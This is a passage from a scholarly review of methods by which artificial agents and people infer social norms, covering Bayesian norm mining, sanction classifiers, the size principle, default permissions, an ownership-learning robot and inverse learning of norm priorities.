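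The learner then explores the norms by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a kind of random search. It starts with a norm generated at random from the grammar and replaces one part of it with a newly generated part. If the new norm explains the observations better, allowing for its prior and for how the search proposes changes, the learner moves to it. Otherwise, the learner moves to it only some of the time. Over a long enough run, the search visits each norm roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also penalise norms that explain the observations no better than "no norm" does.

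In the main test, a simulated robot arm moves five blocks into three zones. Under the norm, after a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, except that square blocks may always go into zone 3. The learner sees the moves but no sanctions. When the arm ignored the norm in up to a quarter of the runs, the true norm or an equivalent one usually had the highest posterior probability. At higher rates, "no norm" sometimes had the highest probability instead.

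Precision ranged from 77% to 98% and recall from 88% to 98%, even when the learner had settled on the wrong norm. Part of this success may be luck, because the norm applies only after a red block lands in zone 1. If only one of the five blocks were red, at least 82% of random runs would comply.

On the older graph problem, the search did about as well as the method with a fixed list when 1% of travellers ignored the norms, and somewhat worse at 30%. It also had trouble converging. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten searches at a time and compared them using a statistic that should fall towards 1 as the searches come to agree, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. They argue that the searches can still find a good norm, which seems fair, but a learner shouldn't use them to estimate its uncertainty.

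### Sanctions between countries

All of these experiments use simulated agents, but Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the Bayesian approach to a year of news about relations between governments. GDELT is a database of events that a program extracts from news reports. They sorted the events into 20 types, such as consulting, threatening and providing aid, and linked those that appeared in the same reports. This gave them 513,906 sequences of events, each between two countries.

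The learner can't list a government's possible plans the way it can list the routes on a map. Murali and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model to predict each event from the ones before it, and used its predictions to represent a world without norms. They then tested whether adding an obligation or a prohibition made the sequences more probable, estimating each norm's compliance and sanction rates from the data.

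They found 173 norms that were more probable than "no norm", of which 154 were conditional obligations, 16 were conditional prohibitions and three were unconditional obligations. The norm with the highest odds was an unconditional obligation to consult the other country. To check whether this could be due to chance, they generated 58 artificial data sets from the model without norms. Adding the obligation improved the fit to the real data but not to any of the artificial sets.

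It is doubtful whether this obligation is a norm. Governments complied with it in only 22.5% of the sequences, and only 1.1% of the violations were sanctioned. Sanction rates for the six top norms were between 0.4% and 3.2%, whereas Cranefield and his co-workers had assumed 98% in their simulations. At rates this low, an unpunished violation is hardly evidence of whether a norm exists.

Murali and colleagues mention the distinction between what is normal and what is normative, and suggest that their findings may be normative because every inferred norm had some sanctions attached. But countries that fail to consult each other may already be on bad terms, and do unpleasant things to each other for that reason. It would be more useful to know whether these events are rarer after a consultation, but the published counts for the top norms do not include this. The test shows that a model with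 the obligation predicts the events better, but a habit of consulting could also explain that result. Murali and colleagues call for social scientists to check the results.

### Predicting what the group will punish

A learner may not need a formula if it can predict which behaviour will draw a sanction. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier, a neural network that labels behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agents can "zap" one another with a beam, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A target that is zapped again soon afterwards loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while.

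Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, every agent in the group receives a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped. A zap is labeled disapproval and no zap is labeled approval, and the classifier learns to predict the label from what the potential punisher saw. Its training data therefore include unpunished cases, which sanction mining lacks.

Each agent also receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it does not. In the main experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus. The agents learn by reinforcement from these bonuses and penalties as well as the game's ordinary rewards, so they come to punish what their classifiers predict the group will disapprove of.

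Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games. In one, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour shows what work it did last, and grey marks an agent that has been eating instead of working.

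In both games, groups with classifiers earned more on average than groups of ordinary learners. In the berry game, the most common colour grew to more than half of the berries. The number of zaps did not fall in either game, so the gain must have come from better-aimed punishment. Results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If early agents happen to plant blue and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonuses reinforce it.

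These agents' task differs from a newcomer's because there is no norm to find at the start. Vinitsky and colleagues define a transgression as whatever the group has punished, so a classifier that predicts the punishments can't be wrong about the norm. Feedback is a danger for a learner trying to infer an existing community's rules, because once it starts to punish what it believes is forbidden, other learners will take its mistakes as evidence of what the community forbids.

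Further tests in the pollution game show how much the learners depend on seeing sanctions. When each agent saw only the sanctions in its own surroundings, the group still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with public records. In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after a fixed number of steps. When they kept learning throughout, the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility is that random zaps trained the classifiers to label cooperative agents as deserving disapproval. Another is that agents stopped doing what the group punished, so the classifiers no longer saw examples of it and stopped labelling it as wrong, and the behaviour returned. If so, effective enforcement had removed the evidence from which the classifiers learned the norm.

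The classifier also takes only a single picture as input, so it can only learn norms that have visible effects. Its decisions can't be explained the way those of a learner with a formula can.

### Punishers who are late, spiteful or unfair

Each of these learners relies on its designer for the ability to recognise a sanction. Sanctions can be hard to recognise in real life. As Vinitsky and colleagues point out, drivers honk to warn others of danger as well as to tell them off. A shout at a traveller in b might be a warning about the lion. Vinitsky and colleagues' own agents sometimes zap rivals just to get to the berries first, and a classifier could mistake this for disapproval.

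Delay causes a more systematic error. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the example of a speeding fine that arrives days later, after the offence has dropped out of the recent events that the learner examines. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a sanction comes at the same step as the violation. Suppose that a traveller breaks the norm "never b" but the shout comes only on arrival at d. With their formulas and a compliance rate of 70%, the odds of "never b" fall to 0.006 of their previous value, exactly as if nobody had reacted. The odds of "go through c", an obligation that doesn't exist, rise 29-fold because that norm is violated at d. A learner could allow for delay by considering all the earlier steps that might have provoked the shout, as Cranefield and colleagues suggest, but each sanction would then be weaker evidence for any one norm.

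Their model allows for malicious punishment, but only if it is random, and a bystander with a grudge is more consistent than that. If one person who dislikes visitors shouts at three travellers in c, the learner treats the shouts as independent, and at 70% compliance the odds of "never c" rise by a factor of about 25,000. Two trips through c without a shout would undo this, but there may be none if the person is always there. Savarimuthu and colleagues expect that other agents, when asked, will expose such private rules. Cranefield and colleagues propose tracking who punishes, so that the learner can discount anyone who often punishes agents with a good reputation. Counting different punishers instead of shouts would also help, since a norm exists only if enough people demand compliance.

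Unfair enforcement can hide a real norm. Suppose people punish only half of the trips through b because they let their friends off, but the learner assumes the paper's punishment rate of 98%. At 70% compliance, seeing one punished trip and one unpunished trip would cut the learner's odds on "never b" to 0.18 times their previous value. A learner that knew the true rate would more than double its odds after the same two trips. Estimating the rate from the data, as Murali and colleagues did, corrects the average but doesn't account for who gets let off.

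If bystanders shout only at strangers, the learner may conclude that b is closed only to strangers, but a general ban with biased enforcement would explain the shouting equally well. Observing more shouting won't show which explanation is right, though observing the locals' own journeys might. If locals go round b even when going through it would save them time and nobody would shout at them, the ban probably applies to them too.

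## How wide a prohibition is and what stays permitted

A learner may be certain that several acts broke a rule and still not know how much the rule covers. Suppose a newcomer to an office sees the manager tell off three colleagues who are eating soup, curry and noodles at their desks. The canteen sells four hot dishes, including these three, and eight cold ones. The reprimands fit both "no hot food at desks" and "no food at desks", so the newcomer can't tell whether the cold dishes are allowed.

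### The size principle

According to the size principle, the learner should favour the smallest rule that fits. The principle assumes that the examples are random draws from whatever the true rule forbids. If rule h forbids |h| acts, and each is equally likely to turn up, then n examples have the probability

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h forbids all of them, and 0 otherwise

The narrow rule forbids four dishes, so the three reprimands have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1/64. The wide rule forbids twelve, which gives (1/12)³, or 1/1,728. The reprimands therefore favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. Under the wide rule, it would be a coincidence that the manager never caught anybody with a sandwich. A single reprimand for a sandwich would rule out the narrow rule.

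May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with a friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, always getting a number below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they are about 460 times as probable with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

The same reasoning made compliant examples favour the formula that permits least, whereas violations favour the rule that forbids least. A learner with both kinds of example can therefore narrow down the boundary between permitted and forbidden behaviour from both sides.

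The ratio of 27 reflects only the examples, so the learner has to multiply it by the prior odds. If offices ban all food nine times as often as they ban only hot food, the odds in favour of the narrow rule are 3 to 1.

### Examples that nobody drew at random

The narrow rule loses its advantage if the examples are picked without regard to the rule. Suppose the newcomer picks three desks this way and notes what each person is eating and whether the manager objects. If people bring the same food whichever rule holds, the chance of seeing soup, curry and noodles is the same under both. Both rules also predict all three reprimands, so the ratio is 1. To tell the rules apart, this newcomer has to wait until somebody eats a sandwich and see whether the manager objects.

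In an intermediate case, where hot dishes make up 90% of what people eat at their desks, 90% of violations of the wide rule would involve hot food anyway. Each reprimand then favours the narrow rule by a factor of only 1/0.9, and three of them favour it by 1.37 to 1 instead of 27 to 1.

The bystanders who shout only at strangers raise the same problem. Suppose strangers would commit a third of all violations of a general ban on b. Three shouts, all at strangers, would then favour "closed to strangers" over the general ban by 27 to 1. But if locals know about the ban and keep out, strangers commit all the violations under either rule, and the shouts favour neither rule.

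People seem to use this kind of evidence. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed violations of an unfamiliar rule, sampled from one of two unfamiliar groups, to 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. According to the summary of the results by Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), adults could infer from a handful of violations whether the rule applied broadly or narrowly, and children could do so by the age of seven.

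### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues apply the size principle to moral rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). Nichols's *Rational rules* (2021) defines an act-based rule as one that forbids people to produce an outcome but not to allow it. An act-based rule against litter forbids dropping a can but not walking past one, while a consequence-based rule forbids both. The consequence-based rule forbids everything the act-based one does, so the two are nested like the rules about food. Nichols and colleagues argue that children could therefore learn narrow rules from sparse and ambiguous evidence, without an innate moral grammar or a special role for emotion.

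*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments in which participants learned a rule from sample violations where somebody's action caused a certain outcome. Participants extended the rule to similar cases with other actions and other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single violation was enough for participants to infer that the rule was act-based.

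The size principle may not justify so much confidence after one example. One example favours the narrow, act-based rule only by the ratio of the two rules' sizes, and nobody knows how to count acts of allowing. If fifty people walk past a dropped can and each violates the broader rule, a reprimand for dropping it favours the act-based rule by 51 to 1. If only one friend standing next to the culprit counts, the ratio is 2 to 1.

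Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also have an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like. Most rules that people learn are act-based, so they expect the next one to be act-based too. Three studies tested whether experience can change this expectation:

- Participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome.
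- Participants learned one or three consequence-based rules. Three made them more likely to expect another.
- Participants read about act-based laws or about laws of strict liability, which apply even to accidents. Those who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

A learner with no prior opinion would behave roughly like this. By the standard formula, the probability that the next rule is act-based is 1/3 after one consequence-based rule and 1/5 after three. But adults have already met many rules. Someone who had seen 100 rules, 90 of them act-based, would lower the probability only from 89% to 87% after three consequence-based rules. Participants may have treated the experiment's rules as a separate system with its own character, which would be sensible for a newcomer, or they may just have continued a pattern.

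The studies are also better evidence about whether the bias can change than about where it comes from. Ayars and Nichols treat its flexibility as evidence that people acquire it from experience, but an innate bias could be flexible too.

May doubts that narrow rules are as typical as the theory needs. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, and a theory of moral learning must also explain how people learn the rules against them. He also thinks instruction leaves out most exceptions. Parents tell children not to lie, and children find out later that nobody punishes white lies.

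How parents choose their examples matters even more. May reports that, in recorded conversations, adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or should not do, and Nichols treats this as evidence for narrow rules. But parents probably correct whatever their children are doing. If they would rarely mention an omission even under a wide rule, the lack of such examples is poor evidence that the rule is narrow.

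### Not forbidden and positively allowed

Once the learner knows how far a prohibition reaches, it still has to decide how to treat actions outside it. A museum may have a sign that allows photographs, or it may have no rule about them. Visitors may take pictures in both cases, but only the sign gives them something to point to if a guard objects. Philosophers call the absence of a prohibition weak permission and an express permission strong permission.

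A learner that watches visitors take photographs undisturbed can't tell whether photography is expressly allowed or nobody has considered it, and a temporal formula can't record the difference. Malle and colleagues treat permission as a type of norm, alongside obligation and prohibition. They describe a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), with a confidence interval around each estimate. An agent could use the interval to distinguish the two kinds of permission, since an expressly allowed act would have a value near 0.5 and a narrow interval, while an act that nobody has considered would have a wide one.

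They also suggest that an agent should check a goal against the duties that apply in that setting before pursuing it, and perhaps ask for clarification if the goal matches none of them. An agent that can't ask needs a default for such goals.

### Two defaults

Philosophers and psychologists have studied two defaults for actions that no rule mentions. Under natural liberty these actions are permitted, and under residual prohibition they are forbidden. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people a few rules and then asked them about an action the rules didn't mention.

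People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty. The evidence that people who had learned permissions infer residual prohibition was less consistent. In the first study, with 114 people, and in another with 49, the permission group's answers did not differ significantly from chance. A further study, with 93 people, found a very clear difference between the two groups. It also included a third group that had learned rules of both kinds. This group's answers differed much more clearly from the permission group's (t = 6.98) than from the prohibition group's (t = 2.05), which suggests some bias towards liberty. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) found the same bias, but also found that people were less inclined to infer liberty when the action might be harmful.

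Stegall and colleagues repeated the experiment and added obligations. They told 120 adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice follow a rule book. One group read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, another that they must not, and a third that they must. Everyone then rated a visit to the green barn on three scales from 1 to 6.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permitted | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
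|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Nobody seems to have assumed by default that unmentioned acts are obligatory. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer natural liberty from obligations too, but the rating of 4.02 was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, and the answers varied a lot. The rating of 2.68 for "forbidden" supports their view better, because it was significantly below the midpoint.

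Children aged four to six were more restrictive. After learning obligations, 23 of 33 said it was not okay to enter the green barn. After learning prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and the older children were more likely to say so. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which studied 120 children of the same ages, likewise found that those who had learned prohibitions remained restrictive until age five.

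### Silence as evidence

Gaus and Nichols explain the adults' answers by how teachers choose what to mention. A helpful teacher who knows all the rules would not bother to say that two barns are permitted if every barn were. One participant reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

A teacher's silence is stronger evidence of permission when the teacher would probably have mentioned a ban. Let r be the probability that the teacher would mention a ban on the green barn if there were one. Silence then has a probability of 1 − r if the barn is forbidden and 1 if it is permitted, so it favours permission by 10 to 1 when r is 0.9 but by only 1.25 to 1 when r is 0.2. If the teacher lists permissions instead, and r is the probability of mentioning one that exists, silence favours a ban by the same ratios.

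Participants in Stegall and colleagues' study had good reason to assume a high r, because they read that the rule book contained only two rules. A newcomer who picks up rules from scattered reprimands doesn't have that information.

Gaus and Nichols also argue that a morality based on natural liberty is well adapted to exploring the new circumstances that open, changing societies constantly meet. This is a reason for a community to adopt the default, but a newcomer has to find out whether the community has done so. Stegall and colleagues point out that adults from cultures with stricter norms might answer differently from their participants.

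### Defaults inside algorithms

Learning algorithms also need a default, and their designers often build one in without presenting it as a claim about the community. When Kasenberg and Scheutz score a formula by the demonstrator's choices, they treat only the observed actions as permissible in states where they saw the demonstrator act, and every action as permissible in states they never observed. In effect, the method applies residual prohibition in the observed states and natural liberty everywhere else. If one traveller goes from a through c and nobody visits b, then only the road to c counts as permissible at a, but every road counts as permissible at b.

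Other methods consistently favor either permission or prohibition. The penalty in Anwar and colleagues' network keeps everything allowed until there is evidence against it, which is natural liberty. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic plan-recognition method treats anything that occurs only in plans nobody chose as a candidate prohibition, which is closer to residual prohibition.

We can roughly test these choices with the calculation about silence, where r is now the probability that somebody would have taken a road if it were open. On the map with three routes, r for the road through b is about 33% after one traveller and 98% after ten. For a village that nobody has reason to visit, r stays near zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz's switch between defaults therefore makes some sense, but their method switches after a single visit, when there is still little evidence.

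### A robot that learns what it may throw away

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that must handle scope, exceptions and defaults together. It learns rules such as "do not throw away anything that has an owner" and is explicitly designed to treat any action that no rule forbids as allowed. People teach it by forbidding or allowing an action on a particular object, stating a rule, or claiming an object.

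To learn a rule from examples, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. When somebody forbids an action on an object, and no rule covers the case, it starts from the widest possible rule, which forbids that action on everything.
2. It adds conditions, such as an owner, a colour or a location, looking for a version that still covers the forbidden object but covers as few allowed objects as possible.
3. When somebody allows an action that a rule forbids, it looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the allowed object and as few forbidden ones as possible, and cuts this out as an exception.

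The robot does not use the size principle. If it has seen only forbidden objects, it gives the rules "throw nothing away" and "throw away nothing of Xuan's" the same score, because neither wrongly covers an allowed object. It can learn how far a rule reaches only from examples of allowed objects.

Tan and colleagues treat stated rules differently, assuming that speakers often leave out conditions but seldom mean something wider than they say. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, but almost never means everybody's stuff. The robot may therefore narrow a stated rule to fit its examples, but does not widen it.

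Ownership adds a further ambiguity. If somebody stops the robot from throwing away an object that seemed unowned, either the object has an owner or the rule is wider than the robot thought. Tan and colleagues had no principled prior for weighing these explanations, so they set a threshold. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the current ones and uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief about who owns the object.

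They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five were unowned. The hidden rules forbade throwing away owned blocks, picking up one person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The table below gives the share of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

| Permissions provided | Ownership known for certain | Ownership uncertain |
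|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Assuming that everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. When at least half of the permissions were given and ownership was certain, the learned rules generally meant about the same as the real ones. They often differed considerably with fewer permissions or less certainty, because many rules fit a small set of examples.

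In another test, the robot had to clear the blocks while a simulated instructor corrected its mistakes. It made an average of 6.30 mistakes when collecting the blocks and 6.32 when throwing them away. A robot that assumes everything is allowed made 8.75 and 15. The second comparison makes the system look better than it should, because the robot was allowed to throw away only the five unowned blocks. A robot that refused to touch anything would therefore have made just five mistakes, though it would have cleared nothing and learned no rules.

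The robot can also drop a prohibition too easily. In a demonstration on real hardware, a user asked it to throw away an object that belonged to another user, and it refused. The user who had asked then claimed to be the sole owner and asked again, and the robot complied.

The system also treats silence as approval. If nobody corrects a choice, the robot stores its own prediction as a new example. This was safe in the simulation, where the instructor never missed a mistake, but if a person looked away while the robot threw out a photograph, the robot would learn that this was permitted.

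## Priorities learned from conflicts between norms

A learner may know exactly what each norm covers and still not know what to do when it cannot obey all of them. Suppose a traveller must reach d by noon and must not pass through b, but the only route that gets there in time goes through b. The traveller has to break one of the norms, and the choice is evidence of which matters more. Journeys on which both norms can be obeyed don't provide this evidence.

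*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines it for an MDP as a case where the probability of satisfying every norm is zero, whatever the agent does.

Choosing the policy most likely to satisfy every norm gives an agent no guidance when its norms conflict. Every policy then has zero probability of satisfying them all, so going round b, going through b and staying at a all day count as equally good.

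Even a single norm can produce a conflict under this definition. Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot must keep every room clean at all times, but a person keeps making messes, so the robot cannot fully satisfy the norm. The definition leaves out near-conflicts. If one policy has a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying every norm and the others have none, the agent will choose that policy, however badly it behaves when the policy fails.

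### Ranking and weighing

The agent needs a way to compare imperfect outcomes. One method is a strict ranking of norms, in which a lower norm matters only if the outcomes are equally good by every higher norm. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) applies rankings to self-driving cars. In one example, a car crosses a double white line to avoid an object, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two trajectories by the highest-ranked rules they violate, and considers lower rules only to break ties.

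The other option is to give each norm a weight and minimise the weighted sum of violations. The traveller example shows the difference if the deadline is written as G(afternoon → d), so that each step after noon spent away from d is one violation. A trip through b violates "never b" for one step. In this example, "never b" has a weight of 5, punctuality has a weight of 1, and there is no discounting.

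| How the agent decides | Detour arrives 4 steps late | Detour arrives 9 steps late |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking with "never b" first | Detour | Detour |
| Ranking with punctuality first | Through b | Through b |
| Weights of 5 and 1 | Detour (4 is less than 5) | Through b (9 is more than 5) |

No strict ranking of these two norms produces the last row. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats weighting as the case where all rules have equal rank. It also allows pairs of rules with no order between them, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest ranking groups of norms and using weights within each group, but their programs use only weights.

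### From weights to behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz's forward method starts with known weights and finds the best policy. It minimises the expected value of

w₁ · Viol(τ, φ₁) + … + w_N · Viol(τ, φ_N)

where Viol is the violation cost, the discounted count of steps to strike out. As in the search for formulas, the planner can keep or suspend each norm at every step, but suspending a norm now costs its weight instead of 1.

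The cleaning robot's weights are 1 for clean rooms, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for keeping humans from harm. Suppose it finds broken glass and can't warn anyone. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. Leaving it for one step carries an average penalty of 5,001, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the person will walk in. The robot therefore vacuums the glass.

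If the robot can warn the person, it does so, even though the person is probably on the phone, and then leaves the glass on the floor forever. The total penalty is 103.96, with 3.96 for the likely interruption and 100 for leaving the room dirty.

These weights come close to a strict ranking, but the robot would still accept a small risk to people. The penalty for a permanently dirty room is 100, so the robot would accept up to a 0.25% chance (100/40,000) of injuring someone for one step to avoid that penalty. Under a strict ranking with human safety first, it would accept no extra risk. But almost every action changes the risk slightly, so the lower norms would hardly ever affect its choices.

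### From behaviour to weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz's inverse method infers the weights from behaviour. The learner receives the norms, a model of the world and some demonstrations. It looks for weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, since multiplying every weight by the same number would not change any choice. It proceeds as follows:

1. As in the action-based objective, it treats the actions that the demonstrator took in each situation s as equally probable, which gives the observed policy π°. A situation combines a state of the world with the states of all the norms' automata.
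2. Using its current weights, it computes Vᵢ(s, a), the expected violation cost of norm i if the demonstrator takes action a and then follows the best policy for those weights.
3. It computes a softened version of the best policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β Σ wᵢVᵢ(s, a)). As in Scobee and Sastry's model, a larger β brings the policy closer to always choosing the best action.
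4. In each situation it has observed, it measures how far the softened policy π_w is from the observed one by their relative entropy, D = Σₐ π°(a | s) ln(π°(a | s)/π_w(a | s)). This is zero if the policies agree. It then adds up the expected values of D over time, with later steps discounted.
5. It changes the weights slightly to reduce this total, moves them to the nearest values that are at least zero and add up to 1, and returns to the second step. This procedure is projected gradient descent.

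Roughly, a norm's weight rises if the softened policy would violate the norm more than the demonstrator does, and falls if the policy would violate it less. The calculation is approximate because it ignores the effect of the weights on Vᵢ. The policy must be softened because the best policy can change abruptly as the weights change, and because relative entropy is undefined if the demonstrator takes an action that has zero probability under the other policy.

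The softening also pushes the learner towards weights that make an observed choice clear-cut, even if the person choosing found it a close call. Suppose a traveller takes the detour that arrives 4 steps late. Let u be the weight of "never b" and 1 − u the weight of punctuality. The detour is the better choice when u > 4(1 − u), so any u above 0.8 explains it. But with β at 10, the relative entropy is 0.69 when u is 0.8, 0.007 when u is 0.9, and 0.00005 when u is 1, so the learner favours values of u near 1.

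### Four ranges in a small grid

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the inverse method on a 3 × 3 grid. The demonstrator starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-left cell is good, and the cell between them is bad. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. The demonstrator's two norms are G good, with weight w₁, and G ¬bad, with weight w₂. The learner's candidate norms also include two distractors, G ¬good (w₃) and G bad (w₄).

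The best policy is one of four types, depending on the ratio of w₂ to w₁. The learner saw ten episodes of ten steps each for one pair of true weights in each range of that ratio.

| w₂/w₁ | What the demonstrator does | True w₁, w₂ | Recovered w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Goes straight up through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
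| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good cell and avoids the bad one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

A rough calculation explains two of the boundaries. The route through the centre takes two more moves than the direct one but avoids one step in the bad cell. Without slips or discounting, the boundary between the two routes would be at 2, close to the actual 1.82. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, an agent in the good cell slips into the bad one on one step in 15. Staying in the good cell is then no longer worthwhile once w₂ is roughly 15 times w₁, close to the actual boundary of 14.

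The routes through the centre and round the right-hand side are compromises that no strict ranking would produce. An agent that ranked reaching the good cell above avoiding the bad one would go straight through the bad cell, and an agent with the opposite ranking would stay away from both.

The learner recovered weights of 0.668 and 0.332 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, but its policy was still right because any weights with w₂/w₁ below 1.82 give the same policy. If the weights add up to 1, this means any w₁ above about 0.355. The demonstrations don't determine where in this range the true weights lie. The drift towards clear-cut choices probably explains why w₁ came out too high, since a larger w₁ makes the direct route more obviously the best.

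In the three ranges below 14, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. For the direct route, the policies matched even in the bottom-right cell, where the learner had never seen the demonstrator act.

Above 14, the policy was wrong in some cells. The learner gave G good no weight and gave the distractor G ¬good a weight of 0.066. Every step is either in the good cell or outside it, so the violation costs of these two norms always add up to the same total, and only the difference between their weights affects behaviour. The true difference, w₁ − w₃, was 0.06, but the learner's was −0.066. The demonstrator's norms favoured being in the good cell, but it stayed away because the bad cell was next to it, and the learner inferred a norm against being in the good cell.

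Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β, which they had set to 150, was too low. The drift towards clear-cut choices fits this explanation. The true ratio was 15.7, just above the boundary, so staying away was only slightly better than going to the good cell. Making the good cell less attractive makes staying away clearly better. They found that a higher β generally improves the results but makes the search take longer.

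### What a choice reveals

Each choice in a conflict reveals only an inequality between weights. A traveller who takes the detour when it makes them 4 steps late shows that "never b" has more than 4 times the weight of punctuality. If the same traveller goes through b when the detour would make them 9 steps late, the ratio is below 9. Repeating the choice with a 4-step delay would not narrow this range, but one choice with a 6-step delay would. A learner could ask the demonstrator to make such a choice, as Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest.

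A learner can also combine inequalities. If "never b" has more than 4 times the weight of punctuality, and punctuality more than 3 times the weight of returning one's dishes, then "never b" has more than 12 times the weight of returning dishes. But if no chain of conflicts connects two norms, the learner can't infer their order from behaviour. It still assigns each norm a weight, and a reader can't tell from the weights alone which of them the demonstrations support.

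Step 1 also makes the method sensitive to mistakes, because it ignores how often the demonstrator takes each action. Suppose a traveller takes the 4-step detour 99 times and goes through b once by mistake. The observed policy still gives each road a probability of 1/2. The relative entropy is lowest when the two roads carry the same total penalty, so the method gives "never b" exactly 4 times the weight of punctuality.

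A learner can also mistake a compromise between norms for an error. Suppose its list of norms includes "never b" but not punctuality. If it sees the traveller go round b on one day and through b on another, it can only conclude that the traveller follows "never b" carelessly. The method therefore depends on someone supplying a complete list of norms.

The running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because the planner must check every combination of norms to keep or suspend. Ten norms give 1,024 combinations at every step, and twenty give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the method impractical for real systems as it stands.

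They compare it with two earlier methods that use rewards instead of formulas. Babes and co-workers (2011) sort trajectories into groups and infer a separate reward function for each group, while Saitake and Arai (2016) learn how a demonstrator weighs several objectives. These methods can explain the same journeys differently. If half of the travellers take the detour and half go through b, grouping would suggest two kinds of traveller with different priorities, but fitting one set of weights would suggest a single kind that doesn't care which road it takes. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing who made each journey.

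### Rules for settling conflicts

Lawyers and designers of multi-agent systems often settle conflicts between norms with general rules instead of weights. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes three such rules, which give precedence to the more recent norm, the norm from the higher authority, or the more specific norm. In its example of specificity, taken from the philosopher John Horty, one norm forbids eating with your fingers and another tells you to eat asparagus with your fingers. The second is more specific, so it takes precedence when you are eating asparagus.

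A learner that only watches behaviour seldom knows when a norm was introduced or who introduced it, so it usually can't rank conflicting norms by recency or authority and has to rely on specificity. But Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, call specificity a red herring. They argue that a prohibition extends to more specific acts, so "don't cook" also forbids cooking vegetables, but an obligation does not. "You must cook" and "you can't cook vegetables" are therefore compatible, because you can cook something else. Cooking vegetables is forbidden whichever norm was stated first, and neither norm overrides the other. When two norms do contradict each other, their calculus gives priority to the one stated later.

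This works well for one person who changes her mind, the case they are considering, but less well for a community's standing rules. Table manners don't normally depend on the order in which a child learns them, but if somebody teaches a child the rule about asparagus first and the general ban on fingers afterwards, the calculus would forbid eating asparagus with fingers.

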